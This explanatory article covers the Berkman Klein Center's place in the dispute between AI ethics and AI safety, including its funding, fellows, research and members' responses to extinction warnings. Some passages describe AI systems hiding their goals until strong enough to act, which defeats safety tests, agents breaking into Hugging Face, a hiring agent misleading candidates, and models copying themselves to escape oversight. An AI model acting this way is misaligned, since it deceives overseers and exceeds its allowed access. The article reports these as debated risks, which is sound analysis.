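# The Berkman Klein Center and the debate between AI ethics and AI safety

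## The center and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society is a research center at Harvard Law School that studies how digital technology affects people and institutions. It began in 1996 by studying the internet. In 2017 it took on artificial intelligence, with money from a new fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI, and its researchers worked at first mainly on fairness, human rights and accountability. By then, other researchers and advocates, most of them elsewhere, were warning that much more capable AI systems might escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The two groups often want the same laws, but they have argued for years about which dangers deserve priority.

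### What the center is

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, helped found the center and is its faculty director. He chairs a board whose members teach law, business and computer science, among other subjects. Alex Pascal became executive director in mid-2025, and Joshua Joseph joined that summer as the center's first Chief AI Scientist. The wider community includes more than 300 staff, students, faculty associates, affiliates and fellows. Fellows are researchers or practitioners appointed for up to a year, who pursue their own projects and speak for themselves. In its call for applications for 2026 and 2026–27, the center offered stipends of up to $75,000 a year and also welcomed applicants with outside funding.

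In *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space*, the Berkman Klein Center's review of 2024, the staff call the center "a big tent" and say there are "no political or ideological tests." In the same review, Zittrain recalls that some members fought the retroactive extension of US copyright all the way to the Supreme Court while colleagues at the center argued the other side.

The center takes no official side between AI ethics and AI safety. Readers have to infer its position from what it funds, whom it appoints, what its people teach and how it frames its events, and some of this evidence is better than the rest.

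The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) lists fifteen new fellows. Addie Achan wants to help communities govern the AI systems that operate among them. Sam Suri will work with James Mickens, a computer scientist on the center's board, on ways to confine AI models whose aims differ from their makers'. Most of the others study how AI affects relationships, work, faith or people's sense of self. The list shows the center's interests, but fellows propose their own projects and may also bring their own funding, so no single appointment commits anyone else.

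Research priorities are better evidence, because the center itself sets them. For 2024–25 the Berkman Klein Center (2024) had three themes: AI, social media and university discourse. The later call for fellows listed five, all about AI: AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps with little supervision), interpretability (reading what a model represents internally), tests of qualities other than intelligence, AI's effect on human experience, and dialogue among accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics (the three camps the center calls the AI Triad). Researchers on either side of the dispute could work on these themes.

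According to the Berkman Klein Center's account of 2025, Zittrain and Joseph taught a course called "Agentic AI and the Law". Teaching is weaker evidence of the center's position in the dispute, because a course on agents can address the concerns of either AI ethics or AI safety.

For the 2024 review, the staff asked six technologists which AI problems society was unprepared for "right now", under the title "The Wolves Closest to the Sled". The six talked about lost jobs, cars that film the street, fabricated videos, energy, unreliable agents and disinformation. None of them raised a machine takeover, as one would expect from a question about the present. A panel in September 2026 discussed the limits of AI instead. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ken Archer of Microsoft put the probability of artificial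 general intelligence at zero, and that an Anthropic researcher on the panel disagreed with him about the technology's limits.

Even the center's senior staff speak as individuals. Pascal told Farrar (2026) of Harvard Magazine, in *Harvard Expert*, that governments should not passively accept AI as inevitable. The headline was about regulating AI like any other technology. Less than two months later, Joseph talked with Farrar (2026) about living alongside self-governing agents, in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*. A person could hold both views, but neither is the center's position.

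### The disputed words

AI ethics is work on fairness, rights, accountability and the harms AI systems do to people now. In this dispute, AI safety is the research and advocacy community most concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

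People on both sides object to these words. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to the dispute that first circulated in 2023, points out that concern for people in the far future is itself an ethical view, and that biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it affects. It adds that ethics researchers use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. In the center's 2024 review, for example, Asmau Ahmed, a former product leader at Google X, wrote of "the existential risk of AI systems amplifying inequities".

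"Safety" is the most disputed term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for well over a decade, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that stopping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AIs to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, responded in the same article that safety work had covered a broad range of harms from the start, and that others were now trying to narrow it. The dispute is partly about budgets, since whoever defines safety decides what a government's AI safety institute works on.

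### The case for putting present harms first

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, presents much of the ethics side's case in a short essay, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023). Combined with the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collect, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI systems already do documented harm, for example in housing, work and education.
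2. Much of that harm falls on people with little power to avoid or contest it, such as closely monitored workers and members of minorities.
3. Attention, research money and lawmakers' time are limited, and speculation about extinction takes them away from these harms.
4. So researchers and governments should deal with present harms first and stop letting talk of extinction set the agenda.

Few people on the safety side dispute the first two premises. The third is an empirical claim, and it may be false. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström 2024), by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, reviews two early attempts to test it. In the first, a study by Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after two open letters about AI risk made headlines in the spring of 2023. The measures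 rose over the rest of the year. In the second, an experiment by Friedrich found that people who had first encountered AI safety concerns afterwards gave more support to work on ethics problems. Both results count against the premise, but GPT-4 came out that same spring and drew attention to AI in general, so nobody can isolate the letters' effect.

Chen's second argument, which doesn't depend on attention being scarce, is that "safety" narrows the range of remedies. He cites the Truman administration's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence". According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that promise ended up legitimating lawful violence and modernizing the police. Chen argues that safe AI could similarly come to mean audits and reporting requirements, while the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable continue.

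The list also omits the premise that the chance of catastrophe is small. Bristow and colleagues think disagreement over this premise may be the root of the whole dispute. The safety side expects that someone will eventually build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while the ethics side considers the probability of this negligible for the foreseeable future. If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, the conclusion fails even if premises 1 to 3 are all true.

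### The case for preparing for the worst

The safety side's argument can be put like this, with most of the supporting detail from Häggström.

1. It is possible to build machines that far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control of the world, and capabilities are rising fast enough that this could happen soon.
2. Nobody yet has a convincing method for giving such a machine goals compatible with human welfare.
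3. If such a machine took over, nobody could reverse it.
4. The harm might give no warning, because a capable machine with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them.
5. So work on alignment has to start before the harm appears.

Häggström argues from evolution that such machines are possible. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, and it would be odd if that search had happened to find the best possible mind. He also cites forecasts of how quickly AI might advance. In 2020 the most ambitious analysis, by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates were less than ten years. He thinks progress could speed up again by orders of magnitude once AI systems match people at AI research.

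The second and fourth premises rest on two theoretical claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping their goals intact. Another such means is hiding their aims until they are strong enough to act on them. Häggström finds this one especially frightening because it would also defeat safety tests.

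Häggström concedes that none of this is proven the way a mathematical theorem is. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, because the machine could understand perfectly well what humans think is wrong and not care. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers have a different complaint, which is that the safety side assigns probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and never explains how they would happen. That complaint was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Berkman Klein Center's home page links to an essay about the break-in by Bruce Schneier, a security expert and affiliate of the center. A break-in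 is far less serious than extinction, but it makes it harder to defend calling the risk "negligible".

### Why the two groups distrust each other

Häggström began his essay expecting to find two camps that accused each other equally. He came away thinking that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, and that the safety people he talks to almost never object to ethics work as such. He guesses that speakers who open every talk with a joke about the Terminator films may come to believe it, and that people used to seeing every social problem as privileged groups against marginalized ones may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone alike. He also criticizes his own side for arguing from the interests of people millions of years from now when it could have said that everyone now alive might die.

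He labels these guesses as speculation, and they should be treated as such. The asymmetry is also doubtful. Bristow and colleagues record safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues" and gloating over their own press coverage. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he suspected that people who work on AI bias were widening the meaning of "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

According to Bristow and colleagues, the ethics side distrusts safety researchers largely because of who they are and who profits from their warnings. Critics describe a small, wealthy, mostly white and male group that mistakes its own priorities for humanity's. Some trace the whole safety agenda to eugenics. Others point out that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing regulators away from copyright and surveillance. Safety researchers answer that a warning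 can be true regardless of who gains from it or who first thought of it. They also complain that critics call them alarmists or cultists and seldom engage with their argument.

### Where their interests meet

According to Bristow and colleagues, both groups think that companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. The two groups also support many of the same policy proposals and worry that flaws built into systems today will be harder to remove later.

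Häggström adds that the two sides share an opponent, the accelerationists, who think the greater danger is that regulation will slow AI down. He admits that people have grouped the camps differently. In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued together that AI poses no existential risk. The critic Émile Torres puts safety advocates and accelerationists in one camp, since many in both groups hope to see superintelligence one day. Häggström answers, borrowing from the blogger Scott Alexander, that companies do not know how to control their AIs, and that until they do, neither people who want less racist systems nor people who fear lethal ones will get what they want.

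### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a company uses an AI system to pick which job applicants to interview. The system learned from ten years of the company's own hiring. When 500 men and 500 women apply, it picks 100 of the men and 60 of the women.

An ethics researcher starts with those figures. Men pass 20 percent of the time and women 12 percent, a ratio of 0.6. Under the US government's Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The researcher also asks whether the old hiring records carried old prejudices into the system, whether a rejected applicant can find out why and appeal, who is liable, and whether the company should be ranking people by machine at all. By Chen's argument, the last question matters most, because a system can pass every audit and still use data that workers never agreed to give.

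A safety researcher would acknowledge that this program poses no threat to civilization, but she would be interested in how it was trained. The company wanted good employees, but it rewarded the program for picking people who resembled past employees, and the program learned to do that. She would ask whether it behaves in use as it did in testing. She would worry more about its successor, an agent that looks up candidates online, writes to them and books interviews, with a target of filling posts quickly. Equal pass rates for men and women would not show whether the agent would mislead candidates to meet that target, or whether anyone would notice and be able to stop it.

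Both researchers need to know what the model has actually learned. They also want outside testing before the company relies on it, a person with the power to overrule it, and someone who answers for its mistakes. One tool that would help them both is TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows in real time what a chatbot has inferred about its user's age or gender and how the inference changes its replies. The computer scientists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg presented it at a workshop the center ran in 2025. A similar display for the screening system might reveal that the model infers an applicant's sex from a résumé with no name on it. The ethics researcher would see this as evidence of discrimination, and the safety researcher would see it as a small success in reading a model's internals. Workshop participants also discussed the risk that such a display might itself reinforce bias or help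 someone misuse the system, which would matter to both researchers.

They would still disagree about what to call the fault. Bristow and colleagues object to calling a biased hiring decision mere "misalignment", which sounds to them like a euphemism. The word may also be inaccurate here. If the company's managers would rather hire men, a system that favors men does what its users intend, so it is aligned even though it discriminates. Progress on alignment in that sense would not help the women it turned away.

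## 2017 to 2022: research on fairness and rights, and the charge of serving industry

In its first five years of work on AI, the center mostly studied the kinds of questions that ethics researchers ask. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative funded this work. The fund started in January 2017 with two "anchor institutions", the center and the Media Lab, a technology and design laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to a 2022 evaluation by Etulain, Barry and Horváth for the research firm Caribou Digital, the fund wanted people to develop and use AI "in a way which vindicates social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice".

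The founders mostly gave present-day examples, though their aim did not exclude work on catastrophic risk. When Harvard Law School announced the fund, it mentioned news stories, loans and jobs. Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, asked in MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* how to keep machines from perpetuating and amplifying human biases.

Zittrain came closer to a safety concern. He said in the same article that "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people" connects these developments. He thought this shift was sometimes good, because it frees people for other things, and sometimes "profoundly worrisome", because it separates big decisions from human understanding and accountability. A safety researcher could agree with all of this, but Zittrain seems to have had in mind people who hand decisions over, as a judge does when she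 defers to a risk score. Safety researchers worry most about machines that keep control when people want it back.

The fund's board also planned to seek advice from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. So the founders knew about the safety side of the debate and meant to hear from it, but the amount they spent on safety research is a better test of their priorities.

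### Who paid, and who received the money

The launch announcement put the fund at $27 million. The donors were the Knight Foundation, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, and the investor Jim Pallotta. Etulain and colleagues put the total at $26 million, with $10 million each from Hoffman and from Luminate, an Omidyar organization, $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett. Their list leaves out Pallotta, which may explain the difference. On either count, roughly three quarters of the money came from two technology fortunes. Hoffman and Omidyar were also among the fund's principals, according to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, alongside Ito, Zittrain and Urs Gasser, then the center's executive director.

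By 2022 the Initiative had given $23.3 million to 39 grantees. The two anchors received $14.5 million, or 62 percent. Most of the other grantees came to the fund through contacts of the anchors or of its director, Tim Hwang. Five grants worth about $1.3 million went to other Harvard programs. The table shows the grants that matter most for the dispute.

| Grantee | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
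| Berkman Klein Center | $8,314,773 | Research, fellowships, courses, advice to governments |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | Prototypes and applied research |
| AI Now Institute | $662,000 | Assessing the impact of public agencies' algorithms |
| ACLU of Massachusetts | $500,000 | Campaign against government face surveillance |
| University of California, Berkeley | $400,000 | Fairness and explainability of automated decisions |
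| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $300,000 | Research on pretrial risk scores |
| Leverhulme Centre, Cambridge | $252,291 | Interpretability |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $250,000 | Expert forecasts and a public opinion survey |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $235,000 | Legal challenges to secret software in criminal cases |

Two of these grantees were known for an interest in long-term risk. GovAI grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where academic work on existential risk began. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies both near and distant consequences of AI. Together they received about 2 percent of the money, and the Leverhulme grant was not obviously for safety research. It funded workshops on what explanations European data protection law might require, although it also paid for interpretability research that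 would interest safety researchers too. The Berkeley researchers used the word "align" in an ethics sense, since their grant was for studying how to "better align" automated decisions with fairness and explainability.

### Counting principles

The fund paid for a large body of work on rights. An early example, *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights: Opportunities & Risks* (2018), by Filippo Raso and four co-authors, examined six existing uses of AI: bail and sentencing, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay grading. For each, it first assessed how well people's rights fared under the old way of deciding, since judges and loan officers have biases of their own, and then what the AI system changed. A risk score may free a low-risk defendant who would otherwise have stayed in jail, which serves the right to liberty. The same score may also carry over racial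 disparities from old arrest records, in a form that a defense lawyer cannot inspect. The paper found that each use affected several rights at once, often helping some people while harming others.

This is a sensible way to study a credit score, but it requires an existing practice for comparison, so it is of little use for studying a machine that doesn't exist yet.

The center's best-known study from these years, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, grew out of Jessica Fjeld's annoyance with the many new sets of AI principles. Fjeld, a lawyer at the Cyberlaw Clinic, a teaching practice at the center, recalls in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about another set every other day. The documents shared a vocabulary, but she couldn't tell how similar they were. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic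 (2019) released a draft chart for comment in June 2019, and Fjeld and four co-authors published the full study in January 2020.

"Principled Artificial Intelligence" compared 36 prominent documents by governments, international bodies, companies, advocacy groups and mixed coalitions. Its researchers coded each document's statements by hand under 47 principles, which they sorted into eight themes. A document counted towards a theme if it contained at least one of that theme's principles. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97 percent each, transparency and explainability in 94 percent, safety and security in 81 percent, professional responsibility in 78 percent, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69 percent each. Because the sample was chosen for prominence and variety, these percentages can't be generalized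 to all statements of AI principles.

Two of the themes partly overlap with AI safety. Fjeld and her colleagues defined a safe system as one that performs as intended, and a secure system as one that resists tampering by outsiders. Human control meant that important decisions stay open to human review. A bank could meet these requirements with a well-tested loan model, good passwords and an appeals desk. Alignment is harder to achieve because it concerns what a system is trying to do, including in situations that nobody tested. Human review also fails if the system hides what it is doing, which safety researchers fear a very capable machine would do.

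The sample included the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute drew up in 2017. The 23 principles include designing highly autonomous systems whose goals match human values, and planning for catastrophic and existential risks. But catastrophic risk is not one of the eight themes. The closest match is a principle about considering long-term effects, which the team placed under professional responsibility. The omission does not reflect bias, because the team set out to map agreement, and a count of shared themes will naturally make a minority's main concern hard to see.

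Ben Green, a data science scholar who regularly attended the center's Ethical Tech Working Group, edited a special issue by the group's members. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) used the study's figures to show how quickly statements of principles had multiplied, from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. He thought the principles won agreement so easily because they were vague. Everyone could support fairness without deciding what it required, and almost none of the documents included a means of enforcement.

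### The Caribou Digital evaluation

In August 2021 the Miami Foundation, which administered the fund, hired Caribou Digital to find out what the money had achieved. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents and interviewed 30 people, 25 of them grantees. They also surveyed 37 grantees, eight of whom replied. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators reconstructed a theory of change and judged the results against it. Most of their evidence comes from grantees' accounts of their own success, which grantees have an obvious reason to present favorably.

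The evaluators counted more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45, citations ranged from zero to 985. About a third of the papers had at least 100, and nearly a third had five or fewer. Roughly one grantee in three could give examples of informing policymakers or companies, and one in four linked its work to a specific change in law, policy or company practice. Seven grantees reported no effect beyond their outputs.

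The influence the center claimed was mostly advisory. It reported advising an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles 42 countries adopted, and contributing to Germany's AI strategy through a seat on an advisory council. It also ran a technology forum that drew staff from the offices of 36 attorneys general. In 2018, people from the center and the Media Lab had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg to discuss content moderation before congressional testimony.

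The best example comes from Massachusetts, the center's home state, where legislators were considering the use of risk scores to decide which defendants to jail before trial. Researchers from the center and the Media Lab helped draft a letter urging them to examine the pros and cons more thoroughly, and the legislature changed the bill along the lines they recommended. Nobody can prove that the letter caused the change, but in this case there was at least a specific request and an identifiable result.

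Etulain and colleagues' main criticism was that the fund had drawn its grantees from too narrow a range of places and institutions. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States, although the founders had promised an international effort, and academic institutions received 80 percent of the money. The evaluators also found no official attempt to bring the funded projects together, and the collaboration between the center and the Media Lab did not last. They advised future funders to seek out more varied institutions, approaches and places, to define the community's purpose, and to plan from the start how to measure results. Someone from the safety side would add that a fund that finds grantees through its organizers' contacts will probably reflect those contacts' views of which risks are serious.

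### The charge of ethics washing

By 2019 critics were also worried about "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding legal limits. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) quoted the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who said that companies hoping to profit from AI had built an "industry" of ethics washing. Green recounts that Metzinger served on a European Commission expert group of 52 people, four of them ethicists, and was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI should never cross. Industry representatives wanted a "positive vision" and removed the red lines.

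That December, Rodrigo Ochigame extended the charge to the center's own fund. He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group at the Media Lab. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), he argued that the whole discourse served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid enforceable restrictions on controversial technologies. He wrote that companies can accept voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments, such as bias tests, but fight laws that restrict or ban a product. On this argument, research on making facial recognition fair keeps the discussion on adjustments, so few people ask whether the police should have the technology at all.

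Ochigame's main evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab joined. In late 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted a statement on a California bill that would expand the use of risk scores in pretrial detention. Ochigame and three colleagues had concluded from their research that courts shouldn't adopt such scores at all. The draft instead set minimum requirements for deploying them responsibly. After objections, the staff added that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this concession "meek".

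The charge against Ito is that he knew about industry's influence on AI ethics and kept working with companies anyway. In a private message he complained that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", and according to Ochigame he and a co-founder of the Partnership discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ochigame's group urged him to leave the Partnership, but the Media Lab stayed, and Ito kept seeking money from executives and investors. By the time The Intercept published the article, he had resigned from MIT over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He did not respond to its requests for comment.

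The center did none of this. Ochigame names it only as the fund's co-anchor and accuses nobody there of wrongdoing, but his points about the fund do bear on the center. Most of the money came from Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and from Omidyar. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. When companies announced their own fairness programs, they often cited research the fund had supported. These facts are reason for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as Ochigame's article there discloses, so his money evidently doesn't prevent people from criticizing the industry.

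### What the center's scholars replied

People at the center disagreed about Ochigame's argument. Green reports that some readers thought Ochigame had oversimplified, because many scholars and activists who expose technological harm also describe their work as ethics. Others, including the internet scholar Safiya Noble, agreed with Ochigame and pointed out that many of the toughest critics of technology had never called their work "ethical AI".

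Green mostly sides with the critics. He thinks companies have used ethics to present themselves as part of the solution while changing little, and he compares this with older corporate codes of conduct, which he says did more for companies' reputations than for the public. But he won't give up the word "ethics". He distinguishes moral philosophy from a company's ethics program, and he thinks people who abandon ethics to the companies lose something they need to explain what the companies are doing wrong.

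Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar and another regular at the working group, develops this reply in the same special issue. She objects to both ethics washing and what she calls "ethics bashing", the habit of treating ethics as if it consisted of advisory boards and public relations. For her, ethics is a way of evaluating policies, including bans. Salomé Viljoen warns against simply replacing ethics with law. She argues that interested parties fight over law just as they fight over ethics, and that existing law helped create the problems people now want it to solve.

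These are good replies to the claim that ethics as such is a distraction, but they don't show whether this fund helped companies avoid legal regulation. The grants are better evidence on that question.

The strongest evidence against Ochigame is the $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, which used it to hire a policy counsel and campaign against government face surveillance. Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, though the ACLU reported seven in its own survey answer. Such bans are the kind of law that "ethical AI" was supposed to prevent, and Ochigame himself cites one in Somerville, Massachusetts, as an example of strict regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation spent its grant supporting defendants' right to examine the software used to incriminate them, and a Pennsylvania court ordered a company to disclose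 its code to the defense. A fund set up to protect the industry from law would be unlikely to pay for either project.

Still, the ACLU grant was about 2 percent of the total, and all four advocacy groups together received about 5 percent. A few good grants can't refute Ochigame's claim, because it was about most well-funded work and he conceded that some of the rest was useful.

The center's record with its own share of the money is mixed. The OECD principles it advised on are voluntary, which is the kind of measure Ochigame complains about. But Zittrain had argued for years that internet companies should owe their users a legal duty of loyalty, and his work informed the Data Care Act, a 2018 US Senate bill that would have created such duties. Earlier that year, he and Ito also wrote *Interventions over Predictions*, a paper on risk scores in criminal justice, with Chelsea Barabas and two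 other colleagues. They argued that the debate about bias and accuracy was too narrow, and that researchers should use data to understand what drives crime instead of predicting who will commit it. Ochigame's group made a similar argument to the Partnership later that year. So the charge of serving industry is strong against the Partnership, plausible against Ito and weak against the center.

Four years later, ethics researchers would make much the same charge against the safety side's talk of extinction. Green had already made part of that argument in 2021. His first example of an industry coalition for "safe and ethical" AI is OpenAI, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded in 2015 to reduce an "existential threat", with more than $1 billion in donations. He also thought it ironic that the Future of Life Institute had held its conference at Asilomar, where biologists had met in the 1970s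 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. By Green's account, the biologists kept biological warfare and the engineering of human beings off the agenda, and presented the remaining issues as a technical problem that only they could handle.

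## 2023 to 2024: how the center's people answered warnings of extinction

In the spring of 2023, two open letters put the risk of human extinction from AI on front pages. In March the Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honored scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

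People linked to the Berkman Klein Center disagreed about these warnings. Bruce Schneier signed the May statement and regretted it within days. Ethan Zuckerman thought that people predicting doom or paradise were looking too far ahead. Lawrence Lessig later campaigned for a safety law alongside Hinton and Bengio.

### Bruce Schneier's signature

Schneier, the security expert who is now an affiliate of the center, explained on his blog on June 1 why he had signed the statement. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the statement as a comparison of AI with other risks. In a talk that April, he had listed AI with synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as technologies whose power is outgrowing the institutions that govern them. He thought that asking governments to put as much effort into AI as into future pandemics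 was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and said he should learn not to sign group statements.

Schneier still worries about catastrophe, because AI systems and robots act directly on the physical world and because an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to break every machine of the same type. But he doubts that the worst machines will arrive without warning. He borrows an argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects that people will meet annoying, grumpy and mildly belligerent machines long before they meet a murderous one. This is reasonable if machines show their faults, but it doesn't address the case that frightens Häggström, in which a machine behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well.

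Later that year Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. They called the factions doomsayers, who fear extinction; reformers, who work on present harms; and warriors, who cite national security and competition with China. The center's later AI Triad is similar but has accelerationists in place of warriors.

Despite its title, the essay favors the reformers over the doomsayers. Schneier and Sanders call the reformers' concerns "well documented and urgent", and they call the doomsayers' "hype about hypothetical existential risks" a misguided bet. They point out that many of the researchers who warn about AI are still building it at full speed. They also object to the rich backers of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Some of this criticism is hearsay, such as their report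 that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of prominent safety centers, is "widely believed" to have made dismissive remarks about climate change.

They don't think society has to choose, since it is "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time". But they also fear that talk of apocalypse will distract people from immediate concerns. If society could tackle several problems at once, that distraction would matter much less. They call for openness about how companies develop AI, legal standards for what it does, and stronger limits on corporate power, which are all familiar proposals from the ethics side. They also want a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies. The investors they associate with resistance to regulation include Reid Hoffman, one of the two largest donors to the center's first AI fund.

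### Ethan Zuckerman on doomers and accelerationists

In January 2024, the Berkman Klein Center promoted an essay that Zuckerman, a media scholar and faculty associate of the center, had written for the British magazine Prospect. The essay began with the boardroom fight of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Zuckerman saw the fight as a quarrel between "doomers", who think AI could destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who think that slowing AI down would lead to deaths in the future.

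He thinks these enemies are closely related because both claim to act for countless people who do not exist yet. He follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping philosophies that includes transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limitations, and longtermism, the view that we have serious responsibilities to people in the distant future.

Zuckerman objects that people are bad at solving problems far from their own experience. He cites the many failures of international development, where outsiders imported solutions that had worked somewhere else. He would rather look at the lasting effects of systems already in use. The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI had analyzed text from 15 million websites that companies used to train models, and found that it was weighted heavily toward American and British sources. Zuckerman fears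 that models trained on such text will pass its gaps on to everyone who learns from them. He wants developers to collect more knowledge from marginalized people in the global south.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims to know what people will need in a million years, but a poor one to someone who thinks AI may kill people who are alive now. Zuckerman calls the danger of killer AIs "distant" without arguing that it is.

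### "The Wolves Closest to the Sled"

At the end of 2024 the center's staff also concentrated on the near future. They introduced "The Wolves Closest to the Sled", the feature in its *Possibilities & Perils*, with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger's career, then moved on from his films to the six technologists' answers about the present.

Jason Goldman, who advised Barack Obama on technology policy, expected abrupt job losses among illustrators and paralegals. He thought Americans would take this worse than people in Brazil or South Korea, who trust technology companies more. Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving program, worried about surveillance. A Tesla has six or seven cameras, and he wanted to know what the company would do when the police subpoenaed the recordings.

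Tom Graham, whose company Metaphysic makes synthetic video, was alarmed by a TikTok video about a real project of the 1970s, in which Florida dumped tires in the sea to create a fish habitat. After a minute the video introduced a young Australian billionaire who was paying for the cleanup. AI had invented her, using the name and photograph of a beautician from Brisbane. Graham feared that endless invented details like this, too trivial for anyone to check, would leave young people with a false picture of the world.

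Asmau Ahmed, formerly of Google X, thought the electricity grid could not supply enough power for AI and proposed small local networks that generate and share their own. Joshua Joseph, then a fellow, complained that AI agents were still too unreliable for ordinary users.

The last of the six was Rumman Chowdhury, whom Schneier and Sanders had named among the reformers. The center described her as an incoming fellow; she also ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates algorithms, and sat on the Department of Homeland Security's board on AI safety and security. She explained that platforms have long caught fake accounts by looking for artificial profile pictures, short histories and suspicious networks of followers, but that someone could use generative AI to give thousands of bots convincing histories and friendships. She thought the public was too reassured by the 2024 election,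 in which misinformation "wasn't so bad", and asked whether anyone was ready for the next one.

Chowdhury's argument is closer to the safety side's than it looks. She concedes that the harm has been mild so far, predicts that it will get much worse, and wants people to prepare before it does. She and the safety side disagree about how far one can reasonably extrapolate.

The title ranks dangers by nearness. It implies that the closest wolf should be dealt with first, but not that the others are smaller or imaginary. The answers probably depended on who was asked as well as on the question. Several respondents came from technology companies, and none of their printed biographies mentions work on alignment. Still, the feature is weak evidence that the center dismissed catastrophic risk, because an interviewer asks Zittrain about that risk a few pages later.

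### Zittrain on agents that nobody is watching

In the interview, Zittrain says it seems reasonable to test models in the lab to make sure they don't explain how to build bombs, and "perhaps even" to make sure they don't copy themselves and escape human oversight. But he thinks much more can go wrong "between the lab and the street".

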